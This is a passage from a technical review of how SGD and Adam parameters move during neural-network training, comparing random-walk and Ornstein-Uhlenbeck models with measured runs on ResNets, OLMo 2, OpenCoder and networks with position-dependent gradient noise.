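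Under the four assumptions, replacing the learning rate with the matrix 2C⁻¹/N corrects the shape of the stationary distribution, so the samples come from the exact posterior. The noise covariance C must be invertible, which is a demanding condition for neural networks because their gradient noise is often concentrated in a few directions. The matrix also has d² entries, or about 600 trillion for ResNet-50.

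Mandt and colleagues tested the method on two linear regressions and one logistic regression, with between 3 and 11 features. The full matrix reduced the KL divergence from 18.7 to 0.7 on data about wine quality and from 1,000.9 to 1.8 on data about protein structure. A diagonal matrix, which takes much less computation, reduced it only to 14.0 and 678.4. The measured covariance of the positions also agreed closely with the matrix equation. However, the loss of a linear regression is exactly quadratic, so these results confirm the derivation but don't show that deep networks satisfy its assumptions.

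Yokoi and Sato (2019), in *Bayesian Interpretation of SGD as Itô Process*, cite evidence from Maddox and colleagues that constant Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss often describe training poorly for VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, two deep image classifiers. Yokoi and Sato drop the Gaussian and quadratic requirements and prove that SGD still approximates an SDE, with an error in averages that shrinks as √η instead of η. They also derive a stationary distribution that depends directly on the loss. For a quadratic loss, though, their formula agrees with the OU variances only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, so it doesn't remove the problem of shape.

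### A shell around the minimum

In many dimensions, an OU process almost never comes close to the minimum it surrounds. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein study a process with the same pull α = ηh in each of d directions, starting at the minimum, with random steps whose variances add up to 1. Each coordinate has a stationary variance of 1/(dα(2 − α)). Adding up d of these gives the expected squared distance from the minimum, so the typical distance is

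1/√(α(2 − α))

The relative spread of the squared distance is √(2/d), as it was for the free walk, so in high dimensions the process stays in a thin shell of this radius.

Near the minimum the pull is negligible, and the distance at first grows as √n, like that of a free walk. It would reach the shell's radius after 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take as the point of crossover. For small α this is half the relaxation time, because the squared distance contains the factor 1 − α twice per step. The whole transition follows from the one-dimensional balance:

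E|xₙ|² = (1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ) / (α(2 − α))

For α = 0.01, the relaxation time is 100 steps, the radius is 7.1, and the crossover is at about 50 steps. The root-mean-square distances are as follows:

| Steps | Free random walk | OU process, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 7.1 |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 3,000 steps in 30,000 dimensions for several values of α, and the distances levelled off where the formula predicts.

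They conclude that the process is no longer mean-reverting in infinitely many dimensions. This is true of the distance from the minimum, but each coordinate still reverts to its mean. In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.01, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.07 and spends 38% of its time within half a standard deviation of zero. The distance could become small only if nearly all 10,000 coordinates were small at once, which in practice never happens.

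The parameters keep moving on the shell, even though their distance from the minimum stays constant. After 500 steps, a coordinate retains on average less than 1% of its earlier value, and the new position is about 10 units from the old one. This is √2 times the shell's radius, which is the distance between two points on the shell that lie in perpendicular directions from the minimum.

The shell's thickness depends on the effective rank of Σ, which replaces d in √(2/d). With equal curvatures and noise as concentrated as LeNet's (an effective rank of about 11), the squared distance would fluctuate by 43%, too much for a thin shell. Noise proportional to the Hessian produces a thin shell even when the noise is highly concentrated, because Σ is then the same in all directions. But the shell forms only once the flattest directions have relaxed.

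### Averaging the positions

If the parameters circle the minimum at a distance, the average of many positions should lie closer to it than any one of them. The gain is slow to appear because successive positions are so similar. Starting from the stationary distribution, the average of T positions has a variance in each direction of about

2τσ²/T = c/(h²T)

once T is much larger than τ. In effect, T steps supply only T/(2τ) independent positions. For α = 0.01, a single position is 7.1 from the minimum and the average of 100 positions is still 6.1 away. It takes 1,000 positions to reduce the distance to 3.0, and 10,000 to reduce it to 1.0.

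The learning rate cancels out of the long-run variance of the averaged parameters, because a lower rate reduces the parameters' variance around the minimum but lengthens their correlation time in the same proportion. Mandt and colleagues give the general covariance of the average as H⁻¹CH⁻¹/T and show that it stays the same when the learning rate is replaced with any positive-definite matrix.

This also suggests another way to sample from the posterior. When the covariance of single-example gradients equals H, the average of the parameters over as many steps as one pass through the data has a covariance of about H⁻¹/N, the same as the posterior. Without averaging, the covariance of SGD's parameters has a different shape. For the two to match, the pass must be much longer than the relaxation time of the flattest direction, and the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature.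 Together, these conditions require many more batches per pass than half the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The two-parameter valley has a curvature ratio of 100, so it would need far more than 50 batches per pass, but it has only four.

### Principal components and flat directions

PCA of an OU process uses nearly the same calculation as PCA of a free walk. The matrix that turns positions into steps now has −(1 − α) below the diagonal instead of −1. In a long record, the principal components are still close to cosines, with variances of approximately

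λₖ = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)² − 2(1 − α) cos(πk/n)) ≈ 1 / (π²k²(1 − α)/n² + α²)

Setting α to zero gives the free-walk formula. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print 2πk/n instead of πk/n, in both the preprint and the published conference paper. As α goes to zero, their version gives only a quarter of the free-walk variance for the leading components, which contradicts their earlier result. The extra factor of 2 belongs to a closed walk, which ends where it started and has sine and cosine waves in pairs with the same variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein report close agreement between the predicted and simulated variances even for very small α, where the factor matters most, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

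In the corrected formula, the variances are roughly equal up to component αn/π and fall as 1/k² beyond it. This gives a usable number for the transition in a part of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper that a conference referee called a qualitative discussion rather than a quantitative argument. With α = 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps covers ten relaxation times, and the first component accounts for about a fifth of the variance, compared with 61% for a free walk. In the simulated plots of 1,000 steps, the curves are almost identical to a free walk's at α = 0.0001, visibly different at 0.001 and unrecognizable at 0.1.

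The curvature of a real loss varies by direction, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the flattest directions dominate the leading components. Suppose that the noise is equally strong in all directions, and that 99% of the directions have α = 0.1 while the remaining 1% have α = 0.0001. After 1,000 steps, the formula gives each flat direction about a thousand times as much variance along the first component as each steep one, so the flat 1% supplies about 91% of that component's variance. A plot of the first few components would look like a free walk even though nearly all the directions had settled long before.

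The argument assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. If the noise is instead proportional to the Hessian, the variance along component k in a direction of curvature h is approximately proportional to h/(η²h² + π²k²/n²). This variance is largest when the relaxation time is n/(πk), which for the first component is about a third of the record's length. Flatter directions contribute less because they receive too little noise to move far. The directions that dominate a PCA plot then depend on the length of the record as well as on the loss.

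### Where an OU limit is a theorem

The classical theorems keep the number of parameters fixed while the learning rate goes to zero, a limit that may not describe neural networks well because they have so many parameters. In *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) let the number of parameters grow while the learning rate shrinks, with each step using one new example. They follow a few summary statistics of the parameter vector, such as its length or its correlation with the correct answer. If the average motion and the noise of these statistics depend, in the limit, only on the statistics themselves, their path converges to the solution of an SDE.

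Their simplest example is the recovery of a hidden direction v from noisy matrices. Each example is the matrix s·vvᵀ plus random noise, where s is the strength of the signal, and SGD adjusts a vector x in d dimensions so that xxᵀ fits the examples. From a random start, the correlation m between x and v is about 1/√d. With a learning rate of 1/d and time measured in units of d steps, the rescaled correlation z = √d·m soon follows

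dz = 4(s − 1) z dt + 2√2 dW

For s below 1, this is an OU process that pulls z back toward zero. With s = 0.8, its correlation time is 1.25d steps. For s above 1, the same equation pushes z away from zero and has no stationary distribution. With s = 1.2, the average of z grows by a factor of e every 1.25d steps. Simulations in 1,500 dimensions showed both behaviours at these two signal strengths. For any s above 1, Ben Arous and colleagues expect SGD to find the hidden direction in about d log d steps.

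Training can therefore follow an OU process without having found a minimum. When s is below 1, z fluctuates around a point where x contains almost no information about v. Gradient noise contributes to this by keeping the squared length of x near 1, and at that length the loss pulls the correlation back to zero. With a much smaller learning rate, x would first shrink, and the correlation could then grow at any positive signal strength.

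Other models need not have an OU limit. Ben Arous and colleagues also study two-layer networks, where the random part of the limiting equation can vanish at some points. Such a process can stay near an unstable point for an arbitrarily long time.

*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) extends the approach to a single neuron that learns to imitate another. The direction of the pull depends on the information exponent, a number that describes how weakly the neuron's output reveals a small correlation with the correct parameters. If the exponent is 3 or more and the length of the parameter vector has settled, the rescaled correlation always returns to zero. If the exponent is 2, the correlation can either return to zero or move away from it.

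Rangriz works out the case of a neuron that squares its input, which has an exponent of 2. When the label noise has a variance of 4 or less, the process moves away from zero at every learning rate that lets the length of the parameter vector settle. With a variance of 8, it returns to zero only if the learning rate multiplied by the number of dimensions is between 0.0500 and 0.0512. Above that range, the vector's length grows without bound.

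## Measured training runs compared with the baselines

### PCA of a linear model and of ResNet-50

Linear regression is the easiest case for the OU process, because its loss is exactly quadratic. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 10,000 steps of SGD with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They recorded every weight at every step during stretches at the beginning, middle and end of the run, and applied PCA to each stretch.

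At the beginning of the run, the leading components held more of the variance than they would in a free random walk, so the weights were moving in a consistent direction. By the middle, all components except the first had nearly equal variances. This resembles an OU process with a short relaxation time. For ten components to have roughly equal variances over 1,500 steps, for example, the relaxation time would have to be about 50 steps or less. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein judged the resemblance from plots and did not fit a relaxation time, so the agreement is only qualitative.

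They also trained ResNet-50-v2 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for 150,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024. The learning rate fell linearly from 0.035 to 0.0035 by step 141,553 and then stayed constant. PCA on 25 million parameters was infeasible, so they first projected the parameters onto 30,000 random directions. This projection changes squared distances by only about 1%.

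In each window of 1,500 steps, the variances of the second and later components generally matched those of a free walk. The first component's variance was larger than a free walk's, and the excess was largest at the end of training. In the plot of the second component against the first, the ends of the parabola turned slightly outward. A free walk with constant drift behaves this way because the drift goes into the first component and leaves the others almost unchanged. If drift and noise would each move the parameters the same distance over the window, the first component's share of the variance rises from 61% to about 74%. Momentum also raises this share, to about 68% here, but momentum was constant throughout, so it can't explain why the excess was largest at the end.

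Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compare the ResNet to an OU process that starts outside its shell and moves inward. The falling learning rate could have produced this behavior. The shell's radius is proportional to √η, so a tenfold reduction in the learning rate leaves the parameters at about three times the new radius. The last window began about 7,000 steps after the learning rate had stopped falling. At the final learning rate and momentum, directions with a curvature below about 0.0006 have relaxation times longer than 7,000 steps and would still have been contracting.

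The models took larger steps early in training than late. To imitate this, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model with 10,000 weights on synthetic data, with noiseless labels computed from a fixed set of target weights. The model's step length fell exponentially, so they simulated a free random walk whose steps shrank at the fitted rate. The walk's PCA plots looked very similar to those of the linear model, and both sets of plots resembled those of the complete CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs.

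The synthetic model was nevertheless learning throughout. Each update moves the weights along the current input vector, by an amount proportional to the prediction error. In 10,000 dimensions, that vector is almost perpendicular to the target weights, so successive steps look unrelated. With a learning rate of 1/10,000, each step removes almost exactly the part of the remaining error that lies along the input. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the start to the target then equals the sum of the squared step lengths, which is also the expected squared displacement of a free walk with the same steps. A run can therefore match a random walk in both its PCA plots and its total displacement and still reach the target. At a tenth of this learning rate, the squared displacement would be 19 times the sum of the squared steps, which would clearly distinguish the run from a free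 walk.

### Slow growth and ageing

Physicists call growth with a diffusion exponent c below 1 subdiffusion and growth with c above 1 superdiffusion. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) describes an early measurement from 2017, in which Hoffer and colleagues found that an initially untrained network's distance from its starting weights grew as the logarithm of the number of steps. This is slower than any positive power of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds only as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000, whereas a free walk would more than triple its distance.

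Logarithmic growth in squared displacement rules out a free random walk, but not an OU process with many different curvatures. Suppose the network starts far from the minimum in every direction, and the relaxation times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over several powers of ten. With each tenfold increase in the number of steps, the network then gets close to the minimum along one more group of directions, so the squared displacement grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

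In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) measured how far the weights moved between two points in training, rather than from the start. They trained four networks on standard image datasets, ranging from a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights to a ResNet with about 20 million. They kept the learning rate constant and continued most runs long after the networks had classified every training example correctly. For each waiting time k, they recorded the mean squared change in the weights between steps k and k + D.

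In a free walk, or an OU process that has reached its stationary distribution, this quantity depends only on D. The trained networks behaved this way at the start, while the loss was still roughly constant. Once the loss began to fall, the weights took longer to move a given distance as k increased. Physicists call this behaviour ageing, and it also occurs in glasses and other materials that relax more and more slowly after sudden cooling. The ageing stopped when the training loss approached zero.

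A single OU direction can't age in this sense, because its relaxation time is fixed. But in a collection of directions, those with short relaxation times settle first. After k steps, most of the remaining systematic motion comes from directions with relaxation times of about k steps or more, so the collection slows down as k grows.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions as the network descends. They argue against high barriers in the loss as the cause because crossing them would take far longer, and because the networks reached a loss near zero, while the glass model used for comparison gets stuck well above its minimum. Their displacement curves don't show whether the surface becomes flatter or the network converges first along the steep directions of a fixed surface. They did observe typical glassy behaviour when the network had too few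 parameters for its task.

### Superdiffusion and the fractal explanation

In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, Chen, Qu and Gong (2021) estimated the diffusion exponent at successive stages of training. Their main example is a ResNet-14 trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD without momentum for 500 epochs, or about 24,000 steps, with a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.1. They divided the run into windows of 1,000 steps and, within each one, averaged the squared displacement over all pairs of positions a given number of steps apart.

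Until about step 21,000, the displacement exponent c was below 1 over short intervals and above 1 over longer ones. The superdiffusion gradually weakened, and after step 21,000 a single exponent of 0.78 fitted the window. The sequence was similar in windows of 5,000 and 10,000 steps and in other ResNets, with or without shortcut connections. The late subdiffusion persisted in a run ten times as long.

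Chen and colleagues attribute the early superdiffusion to a fractal-like loss surface, which has bumps and valleys at many scales. The slope of such a surface varies enormously, so SGD makes mostly small movements with an occasional long jump. The jumps help SGD escape from sharp minima, and subdiffusion later keeps it in a flatter region with a good solution. They also built a low-dimensional model with a fractal loss and used it to show that this mechanism can help SGD find deep minima.

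As evidence for the jumps, they fitted the batch gradients with a Lévy stable distribution, which is Gaussian when its index is 2 and has infinite variance when the index is lower. The fitted index was 1.09 in the first 1,000 steps and 1.58 in the last 1,000. But these fits combine gradients from many weights and steps, and a mixture of Gaussians with very different widths also has heavy tails. Xie and colleagues tested each LeNet parameter separately and found mostly Gaussian noise.

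Drift is a simpler explanation for the superdiffusion, because it can produce an exponent between 1 and 2 without any jumps. The learning-rate experiments of Chen and colleagues support this explanation. At a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 throughout the first 5,000 steps, so the weights moved in nearly straight lines over each window, which occasional random jumps would not produce.

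In this explanation, a lower learning rate η makes the drift keep its direction for more steps. At a rate of 0.001, the parameters need a hundred times as many steps as at 0.1 to reach a place where the gradient points in a different direction. The rate does not change the ratio of drift to noise over a fixed number of steps in a constant gradient, because both displacements are proportional to η. None of the runs with rates below 0.05 reached the purely subdiffusive stage within 500 epochs.

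The late exponent of 0.78 is compatible with an OU process. In a single direction, the local exponent falls from 1 at short intervals to 0 at long ones, reaching 0.78 at about half the relaxation time. Combining many directions can keep the exponent nearly constant. If the noise is proportional to the Hessian, all directions have the same variance, so the squared displacement over D steps is proportional to the sum of 1 − e^(−ηhD) over all curvatures h. If the density of curvatures also falls as h⁻ˢ, with s between 1 and 2, this sum grows as Dˢ⁻¹ for intervals within the range of relaxation times, so s = 1.78 gives an exponent of 0.78. A stationary OU process without momentum cannot produce an exponent above 1 with any distribution of curvatures, because 1 − e^(−ηhD) never grows faster than D.

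### Trained networks that keep moving

Kunin and colleagues studied the end of training, where an OU model should work best. They took five convolutional networks whose performance on ImageNet had already converged and trained them for ten more epochs at the final learning rate of their original training. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, but the distance from the starting weights kept growing, roughly as a power of the number of steps.

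Their model extends the OU process to momentum. The SGD update contains both the current displacement θₖ₊₁ − θₖ and β times the previous one, and expanding the two displacements to second order in η gives

½η(1 + β) θ″ + (1 − β) θ′ + λθ = −∇L(θ) + √η C^(1/2) ε(t)

where λ is the weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, ε(t) is white noise, and time advances by η per step. This is the equation of a particle with mass ½η(1 + β) and friction 1 − β, which rolls over the loss surface while random forces push it. For a quadratic loss and constant noise, position and velocity together form an OU process.

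In a direction of curvature h, the particle is a damped oscillator. Its damping ratio is

(1 − β) / √(2η(1 + β)(h + λ))

The particle overshoots the minimum and oscillates around it if the damping ratio is below 1, and returns without oscillating if the ratio is above 1. For the settings that Kunin and colleagues used with ResNet-18 (η = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.9), the ratio equals 1 at a curvature of about 26. They first tested the model on linear regression with CIFAR-10. The predicted average path along the steepest direction, including its oscillations, nearly matched the measured one.

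For ResNet-18 they assumed in addition that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, C = κH. The stationary variance of the position is then

ηκ/(2(1 − β)) × h/(h + λ)

which is the same in all directions whose curvature is well above the weight decay. To test this prediction of equal spread, they trained the network for five more epochs and followed its path in the plane of two Hessian eigenvectors, the one with the largest eigenvalue and the one with the thirtieth largest. The curvatures differed by a factor of about 6, yet the path covered both directions about equally. With equally strong noise in all directions, the path should have been about 2.4 times as wide in the flatter one.

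The result favours noise that increases with curvature, but it comes from one plane in one network, and Kunin and colleagues judged the shape by eye. The plane's two directions are among the thirty steepest of more than ten million, so the test provides little evidence about flat directions, where training in epochs reduces the spread.

In the same experiment, the position and velocity along each of the two eigenvectors traced noisy clockwise loops. The loops turned at different rates, as the model predicts for directions of different curvature. Kunin and colleagues argue that a real network's path gradually covers a surface around the minimum, because the network has too many unrelated frequencies for the path to close. An earlier paper had suggested that SGD converges to closed cycles.

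The most precise agreement concerns the length of the steps. The model predicts a mean squared step of

η² tr C/(1 − β²)

Kunin and colleagues estimated the noise from one run and used that estimate to predict the step length in other two-epoch runs. They tried 20 batch sizes from 32 to 1,024, 20 learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and 20 momentum values from 0.8 to 0.99. The predictions matched the measurements closely throughout, which confirms that the total noise stayed nearly constant apart from its dependence on batch size. A free walk with momentum has the same mean squared step, so the match doesn't confirm the pull towards a minimum.

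Their equations also imply a test that does involve the pull. At stationarity without weight decay, the average excess of the training loss over its minimum should equal the average kinetic energy of the particle. In terms of measurable quantities,

excess loss = (1 + β)/(4η) × mean squared step

A researcher can check this without estimating the noise or the curvature, but must know the loss at the minimum. The two sides would generally differ if the parameters were wandering freely or still drifting downhill.

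The displacement from the starting weights agrees less well with the model. In the same runs, changing the learning rate, momentum or batch size could move the fitted exponent between subdiffusion and superdiffusion. A higher learning rate lowered the exponent, so larger steps led to slower long-range movement. Kunin and colleagues attribute this to the damping ratio, which falls as the learning rate or momentum rises. In directions that oscillate, the velocity reverses, so successive movements partly cancel.

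However, the damping ratio can't explain long-range superdiffusion. Kunin and colleagues suggest that velocities in strongly damped directions stay positively correlated over long intervals, but under their formula the correlations turn negative. With the ResNet-18 settings, this happens after at most about 130 steps, even in a completely flat direction, because weight decay still exerts a weak pull. A stationary process of this kind therefore can't sustain an exponent above 1 over thousands of steps.

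Two further observations point to slow drift. When Kunin and colleagues fitted longer stretches of the same run, the exponent rose. A drift becomes more visible the longer it continues, whereas in a stationary OU process the exponent would eventually fall as the displacement levelled off. The exponent also changed with batch size, which in the model affects only the amount of noise and not the exponent. Part of this change may come from record length, because the fitted exponent depends on it, and two epochs take about 80,000 steps with a batch size of 32 but only 2,500 with 1,024. Record length can't be the whole explanation, because the exponent didn't steadily rise or fall as batch size increased.

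### Random walks under Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The division makes the update largely independent of the gradient's scale, so the learning rate and weight decay are enough to predict how far a parameter should wander.

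Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, use a random-walk model that Kosson and colleagues had proposed earlier. If uₖ is Adam's rescaled update, a single parameter w follows

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) wₖ − η uₖ

When gradient noise dominates uₖ and the update is unrelated to w, the mean square of w obeys

E w²ₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)² E w²ₖ + a²η²

The coefficient a² is the mean square of the updates, summed over the time they stay correlated. It is close to 1 for a parameter that receives a gradient at every step. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, a single noisy update is only about 0.23η, but each gradient contributes to about ten updates, so the parameter still moves about η√n over a long run of n steps.

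Without weight decay, this is a free walk, and a parameter that starts near zero reaches a typical size of aη√n after n steps. With weight decay, it is an OU process centred on zero, in which λ takes the place of the curvature. The size settles near

a√(η/(2λ))

over a relaxation time of 1/(ηλ) steps. Neither formula contains the loss. Both assume that the gradient doesn't systematically push the parameter towards or away from zero.

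The OLMo 2 language models have public training checkpoints, so we can compare the two cases within one run. Training used a weight decay of 0.1 on all parameters except the input embeddings, the table that holds one vector for every token (a word or part of a word). In the 1-billion-parameter model, the learning rate stayed close to 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the first 300,000 steps. The predicted balance for the decayed parameters is therefore about 0.044, with a relaxation time of about 25,000 steps.

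Between steps 70,000 and 300,000, the decayed weight matrices had a root-mean-square size of 0.80–0.98 times the predicted balance. The gains of the first attention block, which scale that block's output, started much higher and fell from 0.58 at step 10,000 to 0.15 at step 40,000. After step 150,000 they were at 0.055, which is 1.24 times the balance.

The embeddings continued to grow, from 0.020 at the start to 0.068 at step 40,000, 0.102 at step 100,000 and 0.153 at step 300,000. A free walk with a = 1 would have reached about 0.22. Nakatsuka and Kubo estimate that a lies between 0.70 and 0.85. The growth from step 100,000 to step 300,000 alone corresponds to a ≈ 0.65, so the embeddings fell further behind a free walk as training continued.

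Rare tokens lower the average value of a. A token's embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the batch, which happens in a fraction p of batches. Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, where the constant β₂ is often 0.95 for language models. If the token occurs many times in that span, the average is about p times a typical squared gradient, and each occurrence moves the embedding by about η/√p. The embedding moves less often but farther each time, and these effects cancel, so a stays near 1.

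If the token is absent for much longer than the memory, the average falls almost to zero. When the token returns, its new gradient resets the average to (1 − β₂) times the gradient's square. The move is then about η/√(1 − β₂) however rare the token is, so moves no longer get larger to make up for the missing ones. The coefficient a falls to roughly √(p/(1 − β₂)). With β₂ = 0.95, a is about 0.2 for a token that occurs in one batch out of 500.

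Nakatsuka and Kubo also tested the model by training smaller networks of the same design for 22,000 steps, with and without weight decay on the embeddings and on the gains, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations. The embeddings of frequent tokens ended at 0.96–0.99 times the predicted balance with decay on the embeddings, but reached 2.6–3.0 times that value without it and were still growing. The prediction for the decayed embeddings contained no fitted constant, which makes this the strongest quantitative support for an OU process in a language model. However, this result concerns only the size of the parameters and doesn't show that their direction changes at random.

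### A code model that moves less than a free walk

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) measured movement directly in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. According to *OpenCoder* (2024), the model trained on 2 trillion tokens with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which stayed constant after the first 2,000 steps. The run is a good test because, at a constant learning rate, a free walk would cover the same distance in equal intervals.

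Wilam measured how far the weights in one of the model's 24 layers moved between checkpoints and divided the distance over D steps by η√D, the distance of a free walk with a = 1. Over 1,000 steps, this ratio was 0.51–0.67 for the three weight matrices. Over 20,000–30,000 steps, it was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late in training. The early ratio was about the same for short and long intervals, so the weights moved like a free walk with an a of about 0.6. Later, they moved less than half as far in the same number of steps.

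Wilam concludes that successive steps increasingly cancel and that the weights walk within a region that becomes tighter. Weight decay is one possible cause, since it turns the free walk into an OU process. Neither the technical report nor the released files give OpenCoder's weight decay, or even name its optimizer, but the model above shows how strong the decay would have to be. For a parameter at its balance, the movement as a fraction of aη√D is

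√((1 − e^(−ηλD))/(ηλD))

A parameter that starts at zero moves less, because there is not yet anything for the decay to shrink. With D = 25,000 and a = 1, the fractions are:

| Weight decay λ | Relaxation time (steps) | Movement at the balance | Movement from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 333,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 6,700 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 2,200 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

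A weight decay of 0.1, the value in OLMo 2, would reduce the squared movement by 30%, but the measured reduction late in training was 91%. That weight decay would therefore explain about a third of the reduction, and a weight decay of 0.01 would explain about 4%. A weight decay of about 1.5 would be needed to explain all of it. If a was about 0.6 throughout, as the short intervals suggest, a weight decay of about 0.5 would be enough, but that is still five times the OLMo 2 value.

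Weight decay alone also predicts a change in the wrong direction. The norms of the three matrices grew by 81–89% during training, as expected if the weights started below equilibrium. In that case, the movement should have risen from near the value in the table's last column towards the value in the column before it, but it fell by half.

Weight decay may still have limited the size of the weights. Without it, a random walk with a = 0.6 would reach about 0.13 after the run's 485,000 steps. If the weights began near 0.02, a common starting size for language models, they would have grown more than sixfold, far more than Wilam measured. A weight decay of 0.1 would keep their size below about 0.04.

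The loss surface could cause the remaining shortfall if it pulls the weights back more strongly late in training. A smaller *a* could also cause it, for example if the gradients of successive batches began to oppose each other within a few steps. Measurements over short intervals could separate these explanations, because a pull with a relaxation time of thousands of steps barely affects movement over 1,000 steps, whereas a smaller *a* reduces movement over every interval. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart only for the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, so this measurement isn't available for the late part of the run.

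## Noise that changes with position in parameter space

Both baselines use the same noise covariance C at every position. Real gradient noise comes from the spread of the gradients of individual examples, and this spread changes as the parameters move.

### Why the noise can't be constant

Let gᵢ(θ) and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on example i. The example's deviation from the full gradient, gᵢ − ∇L, changes with θ at the rate Hᵢ − H, where H is the Hessian of L. These deviations are the same at every θ only if all examples have the same Hessian. The two-parameter valley has this property, because all four of its examples have curvatures of 1 and 0.01. In a neural network, the curvature of an example's loss depends on the input and on how well the network fits that example.

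The noise disappears at a minimum where the network fits every example perfectly. Each example's gradient is zero there, so SGD stops no matter which batch it draws. An OU process would keep fluctuating around the same point.

In linear regression, the dependence on position has a simple form. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian with zero mean, that the labels contain independent noise of constant variance, and that L is half the mean squared error. For batches of fresh examples, a direct calculation gives

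C(θ) = [2L(θ) H + ∇L(θ)∇L(θ)ᵀ] / B

The second term is never larger than the first in any direction, so the noise variance along a direction of curvature h lies between 2Lh/B and 4Lh/B. The noise grows with both the curvature and the loss. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) similarly proves, for its own model, that the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature up to constant factors.

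Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measured how gradients shrink in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their larger network could fit every training image. Near a perfect fit, the regression formula implies that the noise and the full gradient both shrink as the square root of the loss, so they should stay in proportion. In the experiment, the average norm of the batch gradients fell as the full gradient's norm to the power 0.78, so the noise faded more slowly than predicted. With fewer training images, which are easier to fit, the power approached 1. A smaller network couldn't fit all the images, and its gradients levelled off well above zero.

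### How closely the noise follows the Hessian

Many results for the OU process assume that C is proportional to H. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the usual justification for this assumption requires the network's predicted probabilities to match the true label probabilities.

Zhang, Yang and Tu explain in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* why this condition fails on training data. Each training image has one fixed label, so the condition holds only if the network gives that label a probability of exactly 1. Cross-entropy training approaches this only as the weights grow without limit, and the gradients then vanish. They also note that H and C have different units. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C, so the constant of proportionality must itself depend on the loss, as 2L/B does in the regression formula.

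For fully connected layers, they derive a different relationship. They pair each example in one batch with a similar example in another and find the small change in the weights that would have the same effect as swapping the two. The difference between the two gradients is then roughly the example's Hessian times this weight change. C is therefore proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians, while H is the average of the Hessians themselves, so C gives more weight to the directions of highest curvature.

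To test this, they measured the noise along the 1,000 steepest Hessian eigenvectors of single layers in trained networks. The noise variance grew as a power of the curvature (R² above 0.99), with an exponent near 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. An exponent of 1 would make the OU variance ηc/(2h) equal in all these directions. With an exponent of 1.4, it grows as h^0.4, so it would be about six times as large in a direction with a hundred times the curvature.

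The exponent changed with the batch size and the learning rate, and in a network trained on handwritten digits it fell from layer to layer towards the output. The directions of a whole network therefore need not follow a single power law. The noise covariance matrix and the Hessian still have similar eigenvectors. In a convolutional network, the typical correlation between the noise along two Hessian eigenvectors was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the covariance matrix.

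### Power-law tails from Gaussian noise

The one-parameter model that Ignashin and colleagues studied shows what changing noise does to the stationary distribution. The noise variance at position θ is D(θ) = d + Γθ², and the pull is hθ. In continuous time,

dθ = −hθ dt + √(ηD(θ)) dW

In the stationary distribution, the inward flow of probability caused by the pull balances the outward flow caused by the noise. For the density p this means

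hθp + (η/2)(Dp)′ = 0

Dividing by Dp and integrating gives

p(θ) ∝ D(θ)^(−1 − h/(ηΓ))

Far from the minimum, the density falls as |θ| to the power −2 − 2h/(ηΓ). The OU process, with Γ = 0, has a Gaussian density, exp(−hθ²/(ηd)), which falls much faster. In both models the noise is Gaussian at every position. The power law arises because a few large outward steps take the parameter to where the next steps are even larger.

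The variance follows from the same balance as before:

E θ² = ηd/(2h − ηΓ)

The stationary variance is finite only if ηΓ is below 2h. Above that value, the process still has a stationary distribution, but the average of θ² over a run keeps growing as the run gets longer. The finite steps of SGD lower the threshold somewhat. The table compares several values of ηΓ/h with the OU process at the same d, h and η.

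| ηΓ/h | Variance relative to OU | Tail of the density | Time spent beyond 5 OU standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OU) | 1 | Gaussian | 0.00006% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | power −22 | 0.0045% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | power −6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 2 | power −4 | 0.9% |
| 2 | infinite | power −3 | 1.9% |

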